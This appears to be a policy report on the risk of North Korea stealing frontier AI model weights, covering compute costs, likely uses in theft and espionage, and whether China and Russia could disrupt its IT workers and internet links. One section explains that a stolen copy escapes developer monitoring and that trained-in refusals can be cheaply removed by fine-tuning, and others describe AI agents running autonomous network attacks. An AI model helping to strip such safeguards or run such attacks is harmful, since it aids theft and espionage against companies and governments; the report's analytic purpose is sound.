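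In August 2026 Genians, a South Korean security firm, published a detailed account of AI experiments by Kimsuky, the intelligence-gathering group. Genians had spent months studying logs from a server that Kimsuky used to control its malware. The logs showed three programs for running AI models on a user's own machine, which avoids sending questions to an outside company. Kimsuky had linked one of the programs to a collection of documents that the model could search for answers. It had also collected speech-to-text software and components for building AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. One operator typed questions in Korean, ran them through Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT.

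The logs also contained beginners' guides saved from Korean blogs, and no sign that Kimsuky had trained or adapted its own model. Genians concluded that the group was still learning how to build existing models into its tools. The Indian Express notes that nobody could independently verify the findings. Genians also has a motive to exaggerate the threat, since its report ends by recommending its own security product, but it could have claimed much more if it had wanted to frighten customers.

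Other North Korean units are further along in adopting AI. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) describes how much they use it. Of the eight groups in Infobae's summary, *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026), three use AI throughout their work, four are adopting it quickly and one uses it in a more limited way. People still direct all the operations. One of the heaviest users is Jade Sleet, Microsoft's name for roughly the activity the FBI calls TraderTraitor. Over five days in June, it posed as recruiters from three invented companies and approached people working in cybersecurity, recruitment and AI.

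In the job fraud, AI supplies fluent English and a convincing life story. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes hidden IT workers who use it to fabricate identities and keep their access for long periods at low cost. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that such workers had used manipulated identities to pass technical assessments, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea-backed hacking group uses AI deepfake to target S. Korean institutions* (2025). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned accounts that may have served the same scheme, as Lokmat Times' *North Korea seen using ChatGPT in AI education* reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes Korean-language accounts that sought help with malware and phishing messages, though language alone doesn't show where the users were. The companies noticed this activity because they run the models and can see what customers ask.

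North Korea's own models look much weaker. In October 2026 Kim Il Sung University showed a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom at an exhibition in Pyongyang. It answers questions about science and technology in Korean and English, and warns users not to ask "uncultured" ones. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*, which draws on the research group 38 North, says its makers probably adapted an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* says it is unclear how they built it.

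North Korean scientists also publish very little on AI. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) counted 161 papers from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th of 160. The count leaves out North Korean journals, so it may understate what the country's engineers can do. In any case, running someone else's model takes far less skill than building one.

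### What it would take to run the weights

Developers of closed frontier models do not publish how large their models are, so this report again assumes a model with a trillion weights, also called parameters, at one byte each, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB) in total. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI published in 2025, is about this size. The best closed models may be several times larger.

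A model runs quickly only if its weights sit in the fast memory of specialised chips called accelerators. One common type of server has eight accelerators with 141 GB each, for a total of 1,128 GB. The 1,000 GB of weights fit, leaving 128 GB for the software's working space and a record of what each agent has read and written so far. If the software takes 28 GB and each agent needs 5 GB for a long task, the server can run (128 − 28) ÷ 5 = 20 agents at once. The 5 GB is a guess, and the amount varies several-fold between model designs.

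Running 5,000 agents in the same way would take 250 servers, each with almost nine-tenths of its memory filled by the same model weights. Sharing one copy of the weights among several servers would free most of that memory. Four servers have 4,512 GB between them, which leaves room for 680 agents after 1,000 GB for the weights and 112 GB for software. Eight such groups (32 servers) could hold all 5,000 agents, but each agent would run more slowly because about 160 would share each server's chips instead of 20.

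The prices in the table are also rough. They are $400,000 for a complete server with eight 141 GB accelerators, estimated from the price of the older H100 chips, and $4 an hour to rent each accelerator.

| Arrangement | Servers | Price to buy | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents | 1 | $400,000 | $280,000 |
| 5,000 slower agents, four servers to a copy | 32 | $12.8 million | $9 million |
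| 5,000 faster agents, one copy per server | 250 | $100 million | $70 million |

North Korea could afford any of these. After the Binance theft, the attackers still held $2.4 billion in coins that nobody can freeze. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, says that Chinese criminal groups charge 3 to 5 per cent at each stage to launder the money, according to HeadTopics' *트랙커트레이터 해킹과 TRM랩스의 AI 분석, 북한 가상자산 범죄 실태*. Even if fees took 30 per cent in all, about $1.7 billion would remain, or 17 times the price of the largest arrangement. That would be enough even for a model five times the size.

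North Korea would find it harder to get the chips than to pay for them, because American export rules and UN sanctions both stand in the way. New Atlas reports that 38 North thinks the lack of any large data centre could hamper North Korea's use of the most advanced models. Russia may not be much help. Park Byung-hwan, a former South Korean diplomat in Moscow, points out that Russia has to import such chips itself (RTVI's *КНДР работает над аналогом ChatGPT и отправляет ИИ-экспертов в Россию*). American prosecutors say smugglers have moved restricted accelerators into China, and a few servers could presumably reach Pyongyang the same way. Smuggling 250 servers unnoticed would be much harder, and together they would draw around 2.5 megawatts before cooling.

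A front company could instead rent servers abroad, much as the IT workers rent an address. That would avoid moving hardware across the border, but it would put the stolen file on someone else's machines, and the owner might ask questions or cut off access. North Korea would also need software that fits the model's design. If the hackers didn't steal that too, its engineers would have to work it out from the file and from similar published models, which would probably delay them but not stop them.

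North Korea could easily set up a small installation, but a large one would depend on suppliers or hosts in other countries. Even 20 AI agents working around the clock would be a real addition to a small unit.

### More theft, with no refusals

The developer can't monitor a stolen copy, but the copy still refuses some dangerous requests because developers train those refusals into the weights. Further training can remove them. In 2023, researchers removed most of the refusals from a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, for less than $200. A frontier model would cost more to alter, but a thief with billions of dollars could easily afford it.

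The most obvious use of a stolen model is to steal more money. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* say TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members, and Carlsen puts the core group behind the country's cyber operations at about 20 people. A group that small can prepare only a limited number of attacks at a time. AI agents could study more companies and employees and keep several campaigns going at once.

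Recent models can also do much of the technical work. According to a Microsoft report summarised in Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were the first models to show that they might run complex attacks on their own. In a test, they took full control of a mock company network in 32 steps. Nobody was defending the network, so the result is weak evidence of how they would do against an alert security team.

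North Korean hackers already have ARTEX, a free tool that lets an operator set a goal and leaves AI agents to plan and carry out the steps. It was published in July 2026 for testing network defences. Two North Korean groups, one of them Andariel, have used it in operations since late October, according to Segye Ilbo's *북한 해킹조직, AI로 한국 겨냥 피싱 문서 대량 제작*. Chinese state hackers use it too. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that one group aligned with China gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. The tool does not conceal its activity, which helps defenders. With a stronger model, such a tool would presumably choose its steps better and might be harder to detect.

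The best North Korean hackers may not need a stolen model's help. Carlsen thinks TraderTraitor makes ample use of AI, but he calls the human side of the work, such as courting employees with job offers, its "bread and butter". Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, told Yaffe-Bellany and Volz in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era* that North Korea had people who could have robbed Binance before AI. The hack also relied on a Binance employee looking for a new job, which a more capable model could not have brought about.

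The less skilled hackers might gain more. In April the security firm Expel described a North Korean group that had used ChatGPT and an AI coding tool to write its malware. In three months the group collected data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets holding up to $12 million, though Expel could not confirm how much of the money it took, Infobae reports. Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's account, said that few of the IT workers North Korea sends abroad are highly skilled and that AI lets the others run successful campaigns. However, Binance yielded about 500 times as much as those wallets held, so a great many mediocre hackers with better tools would have to succeed to matter as much as one very good team.

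### Spying and weapons research

Spies who steal documents in bulk have to find the useful ones. Genians thinks the document-search system it found could make this easier, and that speech-to-text software could do the same for recorded calls. Free models already handle searching, translating and summarising fairly well. A frontier model might understand a stolen missile drawing or a long technical argument better, but it wouldn't give the spies a new ability.

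A stolen model could make a larger difference in finding unknown flaws in software. According to the Microsoft report, attackers now typically have a working attack well under 24 hours after discovering a flaw, while repairs take much longer. Microsoft warns that well-funded attackers may stockpile flaws that the software's makers don't know about. A private copy of a frontier model would suit this work because its developer couldn't see which programs North Korea was examining.

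The evidence that a stolen model would help North Korea build weapons is weaker. Anthropic tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. That concern is about beginners, but North Korea's nuclear scientists have carried out six tests, and the United States holds the country responsible for a 2017 murder with the nerve agent VX. Its scientists need textbook knowledge less than they need materials, equipment and opportunities to test, which a model doesn't supply. Biology may be the exception, because outsiders know little about the North's programme and a model that doesn't refuse requests could help a small team with problems its members weren't trained for.

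A more ordinary use would be developing conventional weapons. RTVI reports that Kim Jong Un has inspected drones equipped with AI and wants to prioritise the technology in modernising the armed forces. But a trillion-parameter model won't fit on a drone, which needs a small, fast program to recognise targets. The stolen model could help engineers write that program or simulate a design, though they can already get similar help from open models.

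### Selling the file, or threatening to publish it

North Korea could sell the weights and still keep them. Possible buyers include developers who want to catch up with the frontier, intelligence services and criminal gangs. A buyer could test the model on problems it chose before paying, so North Korea could prove the model was real despite its reputation. North Korea could also trade a copy to Russia for fuel or military technology.

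Stolen frontier models have no public price. A buyer would pay much less than the cost of training one, because it could never use the model openly and others might also have a copy. Each sale adds another person who could resell the model, leak it or talk to the police. North Korea would therefore do best to sell early to a few rich buyers, though it might not sell at all if it wanted the model for its own secret work.

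Extortion is a third way to make money from the file, and it needs no accelerators. The hackers could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid. Hidden IT workers have already tried this with stolen company code. The developer would have strong reasons to refuse, because paying North Korea would break American sanctions and buy only a promise to delete the file. If the hackers published the weights, the developer's customers could get the model free, as could criminals with enough hardware to run it.

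The model could also help with ordinary extortion, in which attackers lock or steal a victim's files and demand money. Help Net Security reports that the first documented automated ransomware attack came in early July 2026. Criminals can evidently automate some of this without stealing a frontier model.

### How much better than what is free

How much North Korea would gain from stealing a model depends on what it would use otherwise. If it can already reach the model through a false account, a stolen copy would be no more capable, but North Korea could use it privately and, with some retraining, remove all its refusals. That matters most for requests that a developer would block or report, such as help with breaking into a bank.

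A stolen model would also be more capable than free ones, an advantage researchers express as a lead in time. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Microsoft estimates a gap of seven months for orchestrating attacks. These estimates are all well below the lead of "at least a year" over China that Trump claims, although a model can score well on tests and still do worse in messy real conditions.

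Suppose hackers steal a model on the day of its release and need two months to get it running. If free models catch up seven months after its release, North Korea has five months with a better model than anyone can download. If they catch up after four months, it has two. Stealing the same model three months before its release would extend those periods to eight and five months. This simple calculation ignores the possibility that Chinese companies will stop publishing their best models, which would make a stolen one useful for longer.

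An unreleased or restricted model is also worth more to a thief because defenders have had less time to fix the flaws it can find. When Anthropic gave a limited group early access to Mythos, defenders had time to repair software before others could look for the same flaws. A thief who had the weights during that period would be able to search at the same time as the defenders. Potential victims would also be slower to prepare, because nobody outside the company would know exactly what the model could do.

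The stolen model then loses value as free models improve and defenders repair the flaws it can find. The results of using it may last longer. An unknown flaw stays useful until someone repairs it, and Microsoft expects known but unrepaired flaws to accumulate for several years. A few months with a very good model could therefore enable break-ins long after the model was out of date.

The evidence suggests that a stolen model would make North Korea more productive at theft and spying for a few months to a year. The gain would be largest in finding unknown software flaws and small in phishing and document searches, because free models can already handle most of that work. The outcome could be much worse if the model is unreleased and has an ability nobody has planned for, but this risk is hard to quantify.

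### Which uses would hurt China

Most of the thefts would do China little harm. China bans cryptocurrency trading, so it has few domestic exchanges to protect, and Chinese criminal groups earn fees from laundering the proceeds. Carlsen doubts that Beijing will take the Binance theft seriously. He notes that ethnic Chinese businesspeople own Binance and that exchanges with Chinese connections, such as HTX and Poloniex, figured in earlier hacking cases, HeadTopics reports. If losses at exchanges with Chinese ties haven't prompted Beijing to act, thefts from American or Japanese companies are unlikely to.

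Espionage with a stolen model would mostly hurt South Korea, the United States and Japan, where Kimsuky and Andariel find many of their targets. North Korea also has reasons to spy on China, since it depends on Chinese policy and doesn't fully trust Beijing, and a better model would help it do so.

A jump in North Korea's weapons programmes would be more awkward for China. China tolerates the nuclear weapons, but each advance gives the United States and its allies a reason to put more missile defences near Chinese territory. A pathogen released by accident or in an attack could also spread across the border. These harms are serious, but they are the ones with the least evidence that a stolen model would make much difference.

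North Korea could sell the model to a Chinese developer, which could help China, or to a gang, which could use it against Chinese targets without having any trade with China to lose. If North Korea published the weights, both could get them. A self-spreading cyberattack made with the model could also reach Chinese hospitals, even if North Korea meant it for someone else.

China's open-weight models complicate the argument for Chinese help. North Korea can download them, and Carlsen worries that wider use of such models will make hacking worse. Beijing has not treated this as a reason to stop their publication, so it apparently accepts that North Korea will have models some months behind the frontier. A stolen American model would close that gap. To persuade China to act against an ally, Washington would have to show that closing it would endanger Chinese banks and hospitals. The best evidence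 would be a description of what the stolen model can do.

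## Could China and Russia stop the operations?

Even if Washington convinced Beijing that a stolen model endangered Chinese banks, China could act only where it had leverage over the thieves. Both China and Russia have leverage because many of North Korea's IT workers live in their cities and almost all of its internet traffic passes through their telecommunications companies.

### Where the workers live

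In the most detailed recent count, published in *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 North Korean IT workers were abroad in early 2025.

| Place | IT workers in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 1,000–1,500 |
| North Korea itself | 450–1,200 |
| Russia | 150–300 |
| Laos | 20–40 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 5–15 |
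| Guinea | 5–10 |
| Nigeria and Tanzania | Fewer than 10 each |
| Cambodia | Unknown |

On these figures, China hosts at least four-fifths of the workers abroad, and China and Russia together host about 95 per cent. In 2023 the UN Panel of Experts gave a much higher estimate of 3,000 to 10,000 abroad. Part of the difference may be a real fall in numbers, because many workers went home during and after the pandemic, but the MSMT also calls its figures conservative. Much of its evidence is unpublished government information, but 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) finds that the report gives a more concrete sense of the scale than earlier work.

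Most of the known teams in China are in the north-east. The MSMT places them in Shenyang, Dandong and Dalian, and names a representative of a North Korean IT bureau in Yanji. One group of 15 lived in the dormitory of a clothing factory near Dandong and built gambling websites. The MSMT links the group's director to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the hackers' parent agency.

China's government should already know about these places. According to Margin Research's *The Fake IT Worker Triangle* (2025), the UN Panel named front companies in Dandong and in Yanbian, the prefecture around Yanji, as early as 2020. It also named a sister company in Vladivostok that had a nominal Russian director but was run by North Koreans. New teams have apparently kept arriving. The Insider, relying on a source of the Seoul news site Daily NK, reports that about ten teams of 15 went to Dandong before Kim Jong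 Un's visit to Beijing in September 2025.

Russia may now host many more North Korean IT workers than the MSMT's table shows. The MSMT reported that Russia could receive 350 to 1,800 of them during 2025, among more than 40,000 North Korean labourers. At least five companies in Vladivostok planned to employ about 140 of the IT workers. Another company there signed a ten-year contract for 25 and agreed to open Russian bank accounts for them. These were plans, and it is unclear how many workers came.

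Less is known about where the hackers live. According to the 2018 US complaint against Park Jin-hyok, he worked in Dalian for a North Korean front company and went home before the Sony breach. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) considers North Korean intelligence most active in Beijing, Dalian and Shenyang in China, and in Moscow and Blagoveshchensk in Russia. Neither source shows that the teams behind the largest cryptocurrency thefts work from China.

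The MSMT finds that hackers and IT workers increasingly share methods and goals, so the difference between them is becoming less important for an AI developer. In a joint statement of 31 July 2026, published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, several governments linked IT workers to the theft of sensitive information. A worker in Shenyang who controls an AI developer's laptop could do as much harm as a hacker in Pyongyang, and Chinese police could physically reach him.

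### The duty to send them home

China and Russia already have a legal duty to remove these workers. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397*, adopted on 22 December 2017, ordered every country to send home, within 24 months, all North Koreans earning income in its jurisdiction and the North Korean officials overseeing them. It exempted citizens of the host country and anyone whom refugee or human rights law protects from return.

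Governments had to report on their progress after 15 months, explain why if they had sent back fewer than half of their North Korean workers, and file a final report after 27 months. The paragraph sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

A fact sheet reproduced in London Korean Links' *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017) put the number of North Korean workers abroad at nearly 100,000, with about 50,000 in China and 30,000 in Russia. Both countries complied at first. Russia told the UN that the number of North Koreans with valid work permits fell from about 30,000 to 11,500 during 2018, and China reported sending home more than half of its North Korean workers. But work permit counts exclude anyone working on another kind of visa. The MSMT says that one Russian educational organisation sponsored student visas for hundreds of North Korean workers in 2024.

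North Korea closed its borders in January 2020, a month after the deadline, so many of the workers still abroad could not have gone home. The borders reopened in 2023, so the closure is no longer an excuse for not sending them back. The Estonian service, citing UN estimates, now reports more than 100,000 workers abroad, most of them in Russia and China. The estimates are too rough to compare exactly, but the workforce seems to be about as large as it was before the resolution.

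The MSMT reports that throughout 2024 China repatriated groups of up to a few hundred North Korean workers, including IT workers, to reduce their number. But when one MSMT member told China about four IT teams that year, China did not indicate that it had done anything, though it may have acted without saying so. The case of Yu Pu Ung, a North Korean banker in Shenyang who moved money for IT workers, is stronger evidence of inaction. A member state gave China his addresses and bank details in 2024, and he was still doing business in Shenyang in early 2025.

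### The Chilbosan Hotel

The most famous supposed base for North Korean hackers abroad was the Chilbosan Hotel in central Shenyang. For years, news reports said members of a military hacking unit (Unit 121 or Bureau 121) worked there.

The evidence for this was thin. SoraNews24's *Inside the luxury Chinese hotel where North Korea keeps its army* (2014) traces the story to a 2009 report by Steve Sin, a US Army major, who relied on a defector's account from 2004. Another defector, Kim Heung-kwang, described a secret Bureau 121 network in the city, according to ChinaFile. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) said only that the hotel "allegedly" housed the hackers. There is no known public evidence from the hotel itself, such as guest lists or network records.

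The hotel's closure is much better documented. In September 2017 China's commerce ministry gave North Korean businesses and joint ventures 120 days to shut, in line with a UN resolution. McMorrow (2018), in *Some N.Korean businesses defy China shutdown order*, reports that North Koreans wearing flag pins were still eating breakfast at the Chilbosan hotel on 8 January 2018. By 9 January, the deadline, the hotel had stopped taking bookings for its 154 rooms, and the woman who answered the front desk phone didn't know why.

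The order applied to the hotel because North Korea ran it jointly with a Chinese company, not because of any link to hacking. The Songtao Garden, a restaurant in Dandong, avoided closure because its North Korean partner had transferred its shares to the Chinese partner in November, though North Korean waitresses still worked there. Caixin Global's *North Korean Eateries Still Feasting on Beijing Diners Despite Shutdown Deadline* (2018) describes an employee at a Beijing restaurant telling reporters that the sanctions did not apply because the owner was Chinese.

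Some of the closures were also brief. *North Korean restaurants back in business in China* (The Korea Times, 2018) reports that a large North Korean restaurant in Shenyang shut on 8 January and reopened in September, after Kim and Xi had met three times. Beijing could evidently close these businesses when it wanted to and let them reopen when relations improved.

The hotel's closure probably didn't hurt the hackers. Chainalysis estimates that North Korean cryptocurrency theft rose sharply in 2018. North Korea was only just turning to cryptocurrency, so the increase doesn't prove that the closure had no effect. But if hackers did work at the Chilbosan, they seem to have continued elsewhere.

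### What a local official can see

Chinese officials can find most North Koreans in their cities without American intelligence. A North Korean needs a visa or a border pass to enter China. Foreigners who stay outside hotels must register their address with the police within 24 hours, and hotels register their own guests. A flat or an office usually also requires a lease, so a landlord knows who is there.

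Company records provide some of the remaining evidence. Arms Control Wonk (2018) quotes a document describing a case that a Beijing bureau brought against a joint venture after the shutdown order. The bureau needed no secret information to establish that the partners had not cancelled their registration by 9 January, because transcripts of site inspections and the city's company database showed it.

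Money is harder to follow. The MSMT says the workers often use accounts in Chinese citizens' names. Yu alone used payment cards linked to at least 15 Chinese banks. Each bank might see only an ordinary customer, but Chinese authorities could compare records across banks once they had a name.

None of these records shows what a person does on a computer. A team registered as garment workers may be writing gambling software in the dormitory, and a team with a legitimate-looking software contract may also be working for an American company under a stolen name. To find out, officials would have to visit, inspect the computers and examine the network traffic. They can order such inspections, but a county police station has little reason to carry one out unless someone in Beijing tells it to.

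China does seem able to find North Korean IT workers when its own secrets are at risk. In March 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly arrested one suspected of stealing information about Chinese military technology, according to a Newsweek report that the MSMT cites. The suspected theft is very close to what an American AI developer would fear.

Russian officials may know even more about the workers in Vladivostok, because they approve the student visas and the employers arrange the bank accounts. But Russia wants the labour, so it has a reason not to stop them.

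### Two cables and 1,024 addresses

North Korea has a single internet provider, Star Joint Venture, which reaches the rest of the internet through foreign companies. From 2010 it depended almost entirely on China Unicom. The main exception was a satellite link through Intelsat from 2012 to 2013, though The Register's *Russian telco backs up North Korea's sole Internet link* (2017) cites evidence that it may have lasted longer.

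On 1 October 2017, a second internet route to North Korea appeared, through TransTeleCom, a subsidiary of Russia's state railway. Its cables follow the tracks to the bridge over the Tumen river. 38 North's *Russia Provides New Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017) describes how analysts found the route in public databases that record which networks exchange traffic. TransTeleCom didn't dispute the finding and said it had long had a connection with North Korea under a 2009 agreement.

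The Washington Post had just reported that US Cyber Command was flooding the Reconnaissance General Bureau's hackers with traffic, in an operation due to end on 30 September. The Russian route came online on 1 October. There is no public evidence that Moscow timed it as a response, but security experts quoted in *North Korea gets second web connection via Russian firm* (2017) thought the new connection would make North Korea more resilient and weaken American efforts to isolate the country.

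The network behind these links is tiny. CircleID's *Russia Providing an Internet Connection to North Korea* (2017) reports that Doug Madory of Dyn Research, a firm that measured internet traffic, counted just four routes into the country. According to Trend Micro's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Internet*, North Korea has 1,024 internet addresses of its own and uses another 256 belonging to China Unicom. Some large universities have 65,000. Many computers can share an address, so these figures don't show how many users there are, but having so few addresses makes North Korean traffic easy to recognise and block. Hackers therefore have good reason to make their traffic seem to come from elsewhere.

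### When the connection failed

Several outages give some idea of what cutting the cables would do. On 22 December 2014, three days after the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony breach, the country, which then had only the Chinese link, disappeared from the internet for about nine and a half hours. Dyn said the pattern was consistent with an attack on a fragile network, but also with a power failure. North Korea Tech's *North Korea gets a new Internet link from Russia* calls the single Chinese connection a point of failure that could take the whole country offline.

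In January 2022 North Korea's internet failed repeatedly, even though it had both Chinese and Russian suppliers. An American hacker who called himself P4x told Wired that he had caused the outages alone, from home, because North Korean hackers had targeted him. A longer failure on 7 June 2025 affected both the Chinese and Russian routes. Outside researchers suspected an internal fault rather than an attack.

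The 2022 outages do not seem to have slowed the thefts. Two months later, North Korean hackers stole more than $600 million from Ronin, a cryptocurrency network used by players of an online game. Outages of a few hours are weak evidence about a shutdown lasting months, but they suggest that hackers can continue an operation through a temporary loss of the national connection, especially if they have colleagues or servers abroad.

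### Russian addresses and North Korean users

Trend Micro's *Russian Infrastructure Plays Crucial Role in North Korean Cybercrime Operations*, published in April 2025, shows how North Korean hackers use foreign internet connections. The security firm studied a campaign that used fake job interviews to infect software developers' computers. To hide, the attackers usually connected through a commercial service that disguises a user's location, then remotely operated rented servers elsewhere and contacted their targets from those.

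They apparently sometimes forgot to use the first layer, which let Trend Micro see IP addresses that belonged to TransTeleCom and were assigned to organisations in two Russian towns, Khabarovsk and Khasan, the latter a mile from North Korea. The addresses include four blocks of 256, or 1,024 in all, as many as North Korea's own national allocation. The Russian registration for one block dates from September 2017, less than three weeks before the new route appeared. Those for the other three date from 2023 and 2024.

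The user of an address registered in Khasan might have been in North Korea, connecting over the cable across the bridge. Trend Micro could not locate the person who used one of the addresses to make training videos for other hackers. It also found that suspected North Korean IT workers were connecting from China, Russia and Pakistan. It had only low to medium confidence that Russian organisations were deliberately cooperating with them.

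Since April 2025, the Russian government can hardly claim not to know which addresses to investigate. TransTeleCom could disconnect them or check who uses them without cutting off all of North Korea. The hackers would probably move to other addresses, but investigators might learn a great deal before they did.

### What each threat is worth

A complete shutdown of North Korea's internet would hurt Pyongyang. 38 North lists its users as government departments, large companies, major universities, foreigners and the military's hackers. The 450 to 1,200 IT workers inside North Korea also need the connection to earn money. But a shutdown would not disconnect a worker in Shenyang or a hacker in Vladivostok, because they use Chinese and Russian connections.

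China's threat to disconnect North Korea from the internet was strongest before October 2017, when it could have done so almost completely by itself. Now, if either China or Russia cuts its cable, the other can carry at least some of the traffic. A country that acted alone might lose influence over Kim and achieve little, so a credible threat would require Beijing and Moscow to act together. Satellite services also cover North Korea, according to Trend Micro, though it doesn't know who may use them.

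China and Russia are instead helping to improve North Korea's internet service. The MSMT reports that China Unicom, TransTeleCom and a Hong Kong provider called Cenbong have worked on expanding or improving it. The MSMT links this work to efforts to base more IT workers at home, in Rason, Sinuiju and Pyongyang. As the service improves, North Korea will have less need to send workers abroad, where another government could detain them. It will also have more to lose from a shutdown, but that matters only if China and Russia are both prepared to impose one.

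Washington might not want a shutdown. The Register points out that a complete cutoff would also remove a route the United States can use to attack North Korean networks. After a theft, American agencies might prefer to keep the connection open so they could look for the stolen file.

Expelling workers would cause more immediate disruption. They could lose their flats, local bank contacts and reliable internet, and managers would have to replace borrowed identities that depended on local helpers. When Polish authorities arrested Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who had supported at least 300 North Korean IT workers, workers soon lost jobs with at least two American companies because he could no longer run the laptops. Removing a whole team could plausibly cause more disruption than arresting one helper.

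But the workers can move. One team left Laos for Vladivostok and began work there in late 2023. Several members of another team in Laos went to China in late 2024, almost certainly on their way home. If China expelled all of the estimated 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers there, Russia's 2025 plans alone would have had room for up to 1,800. Laos, which has hosted North Korean IT teams for years, could take some too.

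Sending the workers home would also achieve less than it once would have. The MSMT thinks the average IT worker in North Korea may earn about as much as one abroad. Workers at home depend more on foreign helpers to get jobs and collect wages, which gives police in other countries more chances to stop them. China and Russia would still need to limit North Korea's internet connection, or companies in Shenyang would keep dealing with the same people after they returned to North Korea.

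### Before a theft and after one

The measures rank differently in usefulness once someone has copied a model. Before a theft, the aim is to make North Korea's preparations slower and riskier, while afterwards it is to find the first copies before anyone makes more. Nobody has tried these measures against a theft of model weights, so the ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Measure | Rank before | Rank after | Main reason |
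|---|---|---|---|
| Expel IT teams and refuse new visas | 1 | 5 | Disrupts jobs and access, but after a theft could send the thief home with the file |
| Detain suspects and seize their computers | 2 | 1 | Could recover evidence and stop further copying if police act quickly |
| Close front companies and bank accounts | 3 | 4 | Makes recruitment and payment harder, but does nothing to a copied file |
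| Block or take over particular servers and addresses | 4 | 2 | Hackers can replace them, but a server may hold the only early copy |
| Cut North Korea's internet links | 5 | 3 | Needs both suppliers, and might delay a file on its way to Pyongyang |

Expulsion is the best preventive measure because it doesn't require China to prove that anyone has hacked anything. North Koreans who earn money in China should already have gone home under Resolution 2397, so officials could present the expulsions as ordinary sanctions enforcement or immigration control and avoid accusing Pyongyang. Experience with the restaurants suggests that this can work. 38 North's *North Korea’s largest overseas restaurant closed down* reports that North Korean authorities withdrew the staff of one, the Pyongyang Koryo Pavilion, in stages once they realised it would probably not reopen. For expulsions to have a lasting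 effect on the IT teams, Russia would have to refuse the workers whom China expelled.

After a theft, the repatriation duty could hinder the investigation, because it requires China to send the worker to North Korea when investigators need him, his phone and his disks to stay in China. China would do better to arrest him under its own criminal law and search his flat before anyone warned his managers. It would also need to take over any server holding the weights rather than just disconnect it, because the server's records might show whether someone had already downloaded another copy.

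China and Russia could interrupt the transfer of a stolen model to North Korea if both cut their cable links in time. If the thieves had put the 1,000-gigabyte model on a rented server abroad and were sending it to Pyongyang at 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take about 22 hours, or nine days at a tenth of that speed. Before it finished, someone would have to identify the theft and persuade both governments to order the cut. The thieves could also avoid the transfer by running the model on the server or asking someone to bring it home on a disk.

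A bridge less than a kilometre long carries trains and lorries between the Chinese city of Dandong and North Korea. Chinese customs officers control the Chinese end, but to find a stolen frontier model they would have to know whom to search, because a disk that holds one fits in a coat pocket.

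## China's enforcement record: the Dandong Hongxiang case and the cryptocurrency brokers

Some of the lorries that crossed that bridge in 2015 carried goods for Ma Xiaohong, the best-known trader in Dandong. One of her drivers later told the Los Angeles Times that the cargo was always wrapped and that he didn't dare ask what it was (*To make North Korean sanctions stick, the ‘gloves are off’*). In September 2016, a few weeks after American prosecutors went to Beijing to complain about her company, Chinese police announced that they were investigating it. The United States has since accused several Chinese citizens of turning North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency into cash, but China is not known to have arrested any of them.

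Most of these suspects lived in China, where Chinese police could arrest them, so the cases are a fair test of whether China wants to act. North Korea might well need a Chinese company to rent servers for a stolen AI model, or a Chinese broker to sell it.

### Ma Xiaohong and her company

Ma started out in the 1990s by buying scrap metal from North Koreans, who were dismantling factories during the famine and selling the scrap for food. She later got to know senior officials, including Jang Song Taek, the uncle whom Kim Jong Un had executed in 2013. By 2016 she was 44, sat in Liaoning's provincial legislature and chaired the Liaoning Hongxiang Group. The group was also North Korea's Chinese partner in the Chilbosan Hotel, where the hackers were supposedly based.

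Her main trading company was Dandong Hongxiang Industrial Development. *In China's Shadow* (2016), by the American research group C4ADS and the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, cites customs records showing that the company bought about $361 million of North Korean goods between January 2011 and September 2015 and sold the country $171 million worth. Coal was its largest purchase, and the proceeds paid for whatever the North Koreans needed.

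In a 2010 presentation, the company claimed to handle a fifth of all trade between China and North Korea. Its trade in the customs records comes to about $112 million a year, less than 2 per cent of the two countries' trade in 2014. The company may have shrunk after 2010 or used affiliates missing from the records, but Ma liked publicity and may have exaggerated.

Two shipments of aluminium oxide attracted the most attention, though they were a very small part of the trade. The company sent them to North Korea in September 2015, and they were worth $253,219 in all. Aluminium oxide has many industrial uses, but it also prevents corrosion in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. *China announces inquiry into company trading with North Korea*, a New York Times report in the Star-Advertiser, says that China's commerce ministry banned its sale to North Korea in 2013. It says Hongxiang also sold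 North Korea aluminium ingots and two tungsten compounds with possible military uses. But C4ADS and the Asan Institute found those products in online adverts, cite shipments only of the aluminium oxide, and say they could not identify the end user.

The researchers used public records and commercial databases to trace 39 ships linked to North Korea. They looked up the companies that owned or managed the ships, then the directors of those companies, then the directors' other ships and companies. The search grew to 147 ships, 167 people and 248 companies. Through one of the original ships, they found a Hong Kong firm that Ma owned alone, and from there the rest of her group. The researchers say the group also helped maintain North Korea's computer infrastructure.

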